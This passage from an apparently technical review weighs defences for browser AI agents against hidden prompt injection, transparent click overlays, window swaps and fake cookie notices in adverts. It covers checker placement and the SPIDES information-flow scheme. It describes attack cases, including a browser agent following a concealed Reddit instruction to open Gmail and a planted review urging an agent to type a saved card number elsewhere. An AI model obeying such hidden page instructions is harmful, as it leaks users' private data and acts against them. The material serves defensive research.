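A hit test in the browser can't detect another program's window. The browser would still report "Place Order" as the target, even though the operating system would send the click to the window above it. The fourth row is therefore a separate check, which queries the operating system for the topmost window at the click point. PUSV doesn't do this. Checking the topmost window should catch a window swap whatever the window's title, without comparing images.

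Picture comparisons would still be useful. Xu notes that the Ubuntu desktop draws its own notifications without adding them to the list of windows, so checking that list can't find them.

In principle, these checks together cover all four attacks, but none of the table's entries for document checks comes from a test of the attack in that column. The table also leaves out some harder cases. For example, if a form sent orders to the attacker from the start, its fingerprint would be the same at both times and the hit test would return the real button, so neither check would detect the attack. Detecting it would require knowing where the shop normally sends its orders.

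Each check must also be able to cancel the click on its own. Requiring two to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would let the transparent layer through, because the screen checks almost never detect it.

### Harmless pages that look suspicious

Ordinary websites routinely hide content. Menu items stay hidden until someone opens the menu, and a button with only an icon often has a hidden name for screen readers. Sites also place transparent standard controls over decorated ones, so a strict visibility check would reject a normal tick box.

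This makes hidden text a poor warning sign by itself. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about eight pages per million. If one in ten ordinary pages had hidden text, a detector that flagged every page with hidden text would flag about 12,500 harmless pages for each page with such an instruction.

Removing all hidden text before the agent reads the page would avoid these alarms, but it would also remove labels the agent needs. Without its screen-reader name, a button with a magnifying glass might appear in the agent's list as just "button". An agent that sees screenshots could still guess the button's purpose, but one that reads only text couldn't.

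A checker could keep short hidden labels that belong to a visible control and remove longer hidden passages, but an attacker could still put a short instruction in a label, as in some versions of EIA. The checker could also mark the hidden text for the model, but the model might still follow instructions in it. The warnings in the EIA experiments had almost no effect.

For transparent controls, the checker could accept a click if the element that receives it belongs to the visible control at the same point. Browsers record which label goes with which tick box, so a program could look this up. But an attacker who can edit the page can create the same connection, so the rule would also need to limit what the control could do.

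Limiting a document fingerprint to the click target and its form would avoid most false alarms from changing adverts. Changes that affect the click would still cancel it, even harmless ones such as a corrected delivery charge.

False alarms also add up when any check can cancel an action. If the checks have independent false alarm rates of *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, the combined rate is

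1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>).

If the three checks have false-alarm rates of 2%, 3% and 5% per action, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 9.7%. Only about 13% of 20-action tasks would finish without a false alarm.

### A test of a document check and a screenshot check

Foerster and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks, though for a visible attack. They split an agent into two models. A planner writes the complete plan without seeing the screen, and a separate perception model finds the elements the plan needs on the page.

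Many of these plans begin by closing a cookie notice, so the researchers put fake cookie notices inside adverts. The perception model found the fake notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The attacker didn't have to add an action to the plan because it already included closing a notice.

They tried two levels of defence:

- **DOM Consistency.** Claude Haiku 4.5 received the user's instruction, the proposed action and a text version of the document. It looked for clicks on adverts or disguised elements.
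- **Multi-Modal Consensus.** GPT-5 also examined the screenshot and judged whether the perception model's answer fitted it.

The document check was useful because a standard Google advert sits in a frame labelled "Advertisement". The advertiser supplies only an image and a link, so the label remains even if the image looks like a cookie notice. An HTML5 advert gives the advertiser more control, and in that case the fake notice replaced the label in the text the checker received.

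| Measure | DOM Consistency | Multi-Modal Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tested | Standard Google advert | HTML5 advert |
| Reported detection rate | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| False alarms on Chrome tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Model cost for the 17 tasks | $11.57 | $18.37 |

The detection rates don't show whether adding the screenshot helped, because each defence faced a different attack. They are also imprecise, since a result of 6 out of 10 trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The paper's explanation of the rates also describes trials in which the attack itself failed, so the rates may not measure detection alone.

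The false alarm counts include up to five attempts at each task. Nearly all the alarms came from real cookie notices that a checker flagged as fake. The exception was a spreadsheet cell that the document checker flagged as a malicious overlay. Multi-Modal Consensus had one fewer false alarm than DOM Consistency, a difference too small to mean much.

The divided agent cost $5.40 without either defence, so the full set of checks more than tripled the price. With all the checks, it used 6.57 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary agent. PUSV's picture comparisons are much cheaper because they don't need a model.

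Foerster and colleagues also built attacks that got past both checks. They designed DOM Consistency to catch clicks on transparent overlays and adverts, but they didn't test hidden DOM changes.

One of their suggestions, restricting a search to the right type of element, would take little work to adopt. Some plans limited their search for the cookie notice to buttons, and the attack with a standard Google advert then failed because the advertiser couldn't create a button. The restriction would help against pictures that imitate buttons, but not against an attacker who can write HTML.

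### Where the checker runs

A check is only reliable if the attacker can't change its answers. How difficult that is depends on who the attacker is.

A malicious script can replace the browser functions that other scripts on the same page use. If the checker runs as an ordinary page script, its query for the topmost element might return a false result. The checker should instead run separately from the page, as an extension can, or through the browser's debugging interface.

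A malicious browser extension is harder to guard against because it may have the same access to the page as the checker and could change the form immediately after the check. To prevent this, the browser itself would have to perform the check and the click together, as in the browser features Jiang and colleagues propose. The user could also run the agent in a separate browser profile without extensions.

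Xu's attacker has the user's ordinary rights, and a program with those rights can often stop or modify other programs that the user runs. A checker running under the same account would therefore have little protection from the attacker. It could instead run under a different account or on another machine.

Xu's set-up appears to have used the second arrangement, with the browser in a virtual machine and PUSV on the host computer. This works better for screen checks than for document checks. The software that runs a virtual machine can copy its screen without help from the programs inside, but the checker has to get the DOM from the browser, which runs in the same virtual machine as the attacker.

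The evidence that could reveal a transparent layer is therefore also easier for this attacker to falsify. Adding a DOM fingerprint to PUSV would help most against malicious pages and scripts. Against a program that controls the whole browser, it would be safer to give the agent a clean browser on a machine where the user's other programs can't run.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The divided agent in Foerster and colleagues' study also has a protection that doesn't depend on detecting hidden instructions. The planner finishes its plan before the agent reads any page, so an instruction on a page can't add a step. If the plan doesn't include sending email, a hidden instruction to send it has no effect.

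But the planner has to anticipate everything that might happen, which makes the agent less capable. Foerster and colleagues tested a separate planner on 109 desktop tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed. The agent with the planner completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

SPIDES is more flexible because its model can continue to plan as it reads. It uses information-flow control, which tracks where information came from and restricts what it can influence. It works with agents that read accessibility snapshots, in the following steps:

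1. The user lists the websites they trust. The operators of those sites label parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted, and state which sites may receive private data. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.
2. Before the model reads a page, SPIDES replaces untrusted text with a placeholder such as "[var_2]". It does the same with private data that would add restrictions to what the agent can do.
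3. The model can send a placeholder to a second model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder, which the agent can show to the user.
4. The model can also ask to see the text itself. SPIDES then treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by that text.
5. Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels and asks the user for approval if the action breaks a rule.

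The rules combine two conditions. *P*<sub>T</sub> holds if nothing untrusted has influenced the action or the data in it. *P*<sub>F</sub> holds if the destination site may receive all the private data involved. Let *o* be that site, *R*<sub>ctx</sub> the permitted readers of everything the model has seen, and *R*<sub>arg</sub> the permitted readers of any placeholders in the action. Then *P*<sub>F</sub> requires

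*o* ∈ *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>arg</sub>.

Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site requires *P*<sub>T</sub>, because the user may have an account there. Typing without submitting, or acting on an untrusted site, requires either *P*<sub>T</sub> or *P*<sub>F</sub>. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

Suppose a shop allows only itself and the user to read a saved card number. An agent reveals the number, then reveals a malicious review containing an instruction to enter the number on another site. *P*<sub>T</sub> fails because the model's context includes untrusted text, and *P*<sub>F</sub> fails because the other site isn't a permitted reader. SPIDES would prompt the user before the agent typed the number.

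The same rules could have stopped the attack on Comet, the browser that followed a covered instruction in a Reddit comment. If Reddit had labelled the comment as untrusted, the second model could have summarised it without passing the instruction to the model that controlled the browser. If the controlling model had requested the comment itself, it would have needed the user's approval to open Gmail. SPIDES wouldn't have had to identify the comment as an attack or detect that its text didn't show on the screen.

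Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites of their own, with 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model reads untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data moves from one site to another, let through 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks, depending on the model.

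With SPIDES, the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard needed only 0.22, but it offered less protection.

The zero depends on two favourable conditions. The researchers labelled the websites themselves, so the labels were correct. They also assumed that the user could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The supervised tests of OpenAI's Operator showed that real users are less reliable.

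Labels are also the main obstacle to using SPIDES on the wider web, because site operators have to add them and keep them correct. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to providing accessibility information. An element can inherit its label from the part of the page that contains it, so an operator wouldn't have to label every element.

The most serious weakness of SPIDES against hidden DOM injection is that it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public by default. If an attacker compromises a script on a trusted shop's site, the script could add a hidden instruction with no label or a false one, and the agent would read it as the shop's own text. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the DOM undermines SPIDES, but leave such attacks to other defences.

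An invisible form field on that shop would pass in the same way, because the agent would see no sign of untrusted influence when it typed the user's name. A transparent layer over "Place Order" would pass too, because the agent clicks in response to the user's request and the labels don't show which element will receive the click. To stop these attacks, SPIDES would need to check whether the field is visible and run a hit test at the click point.
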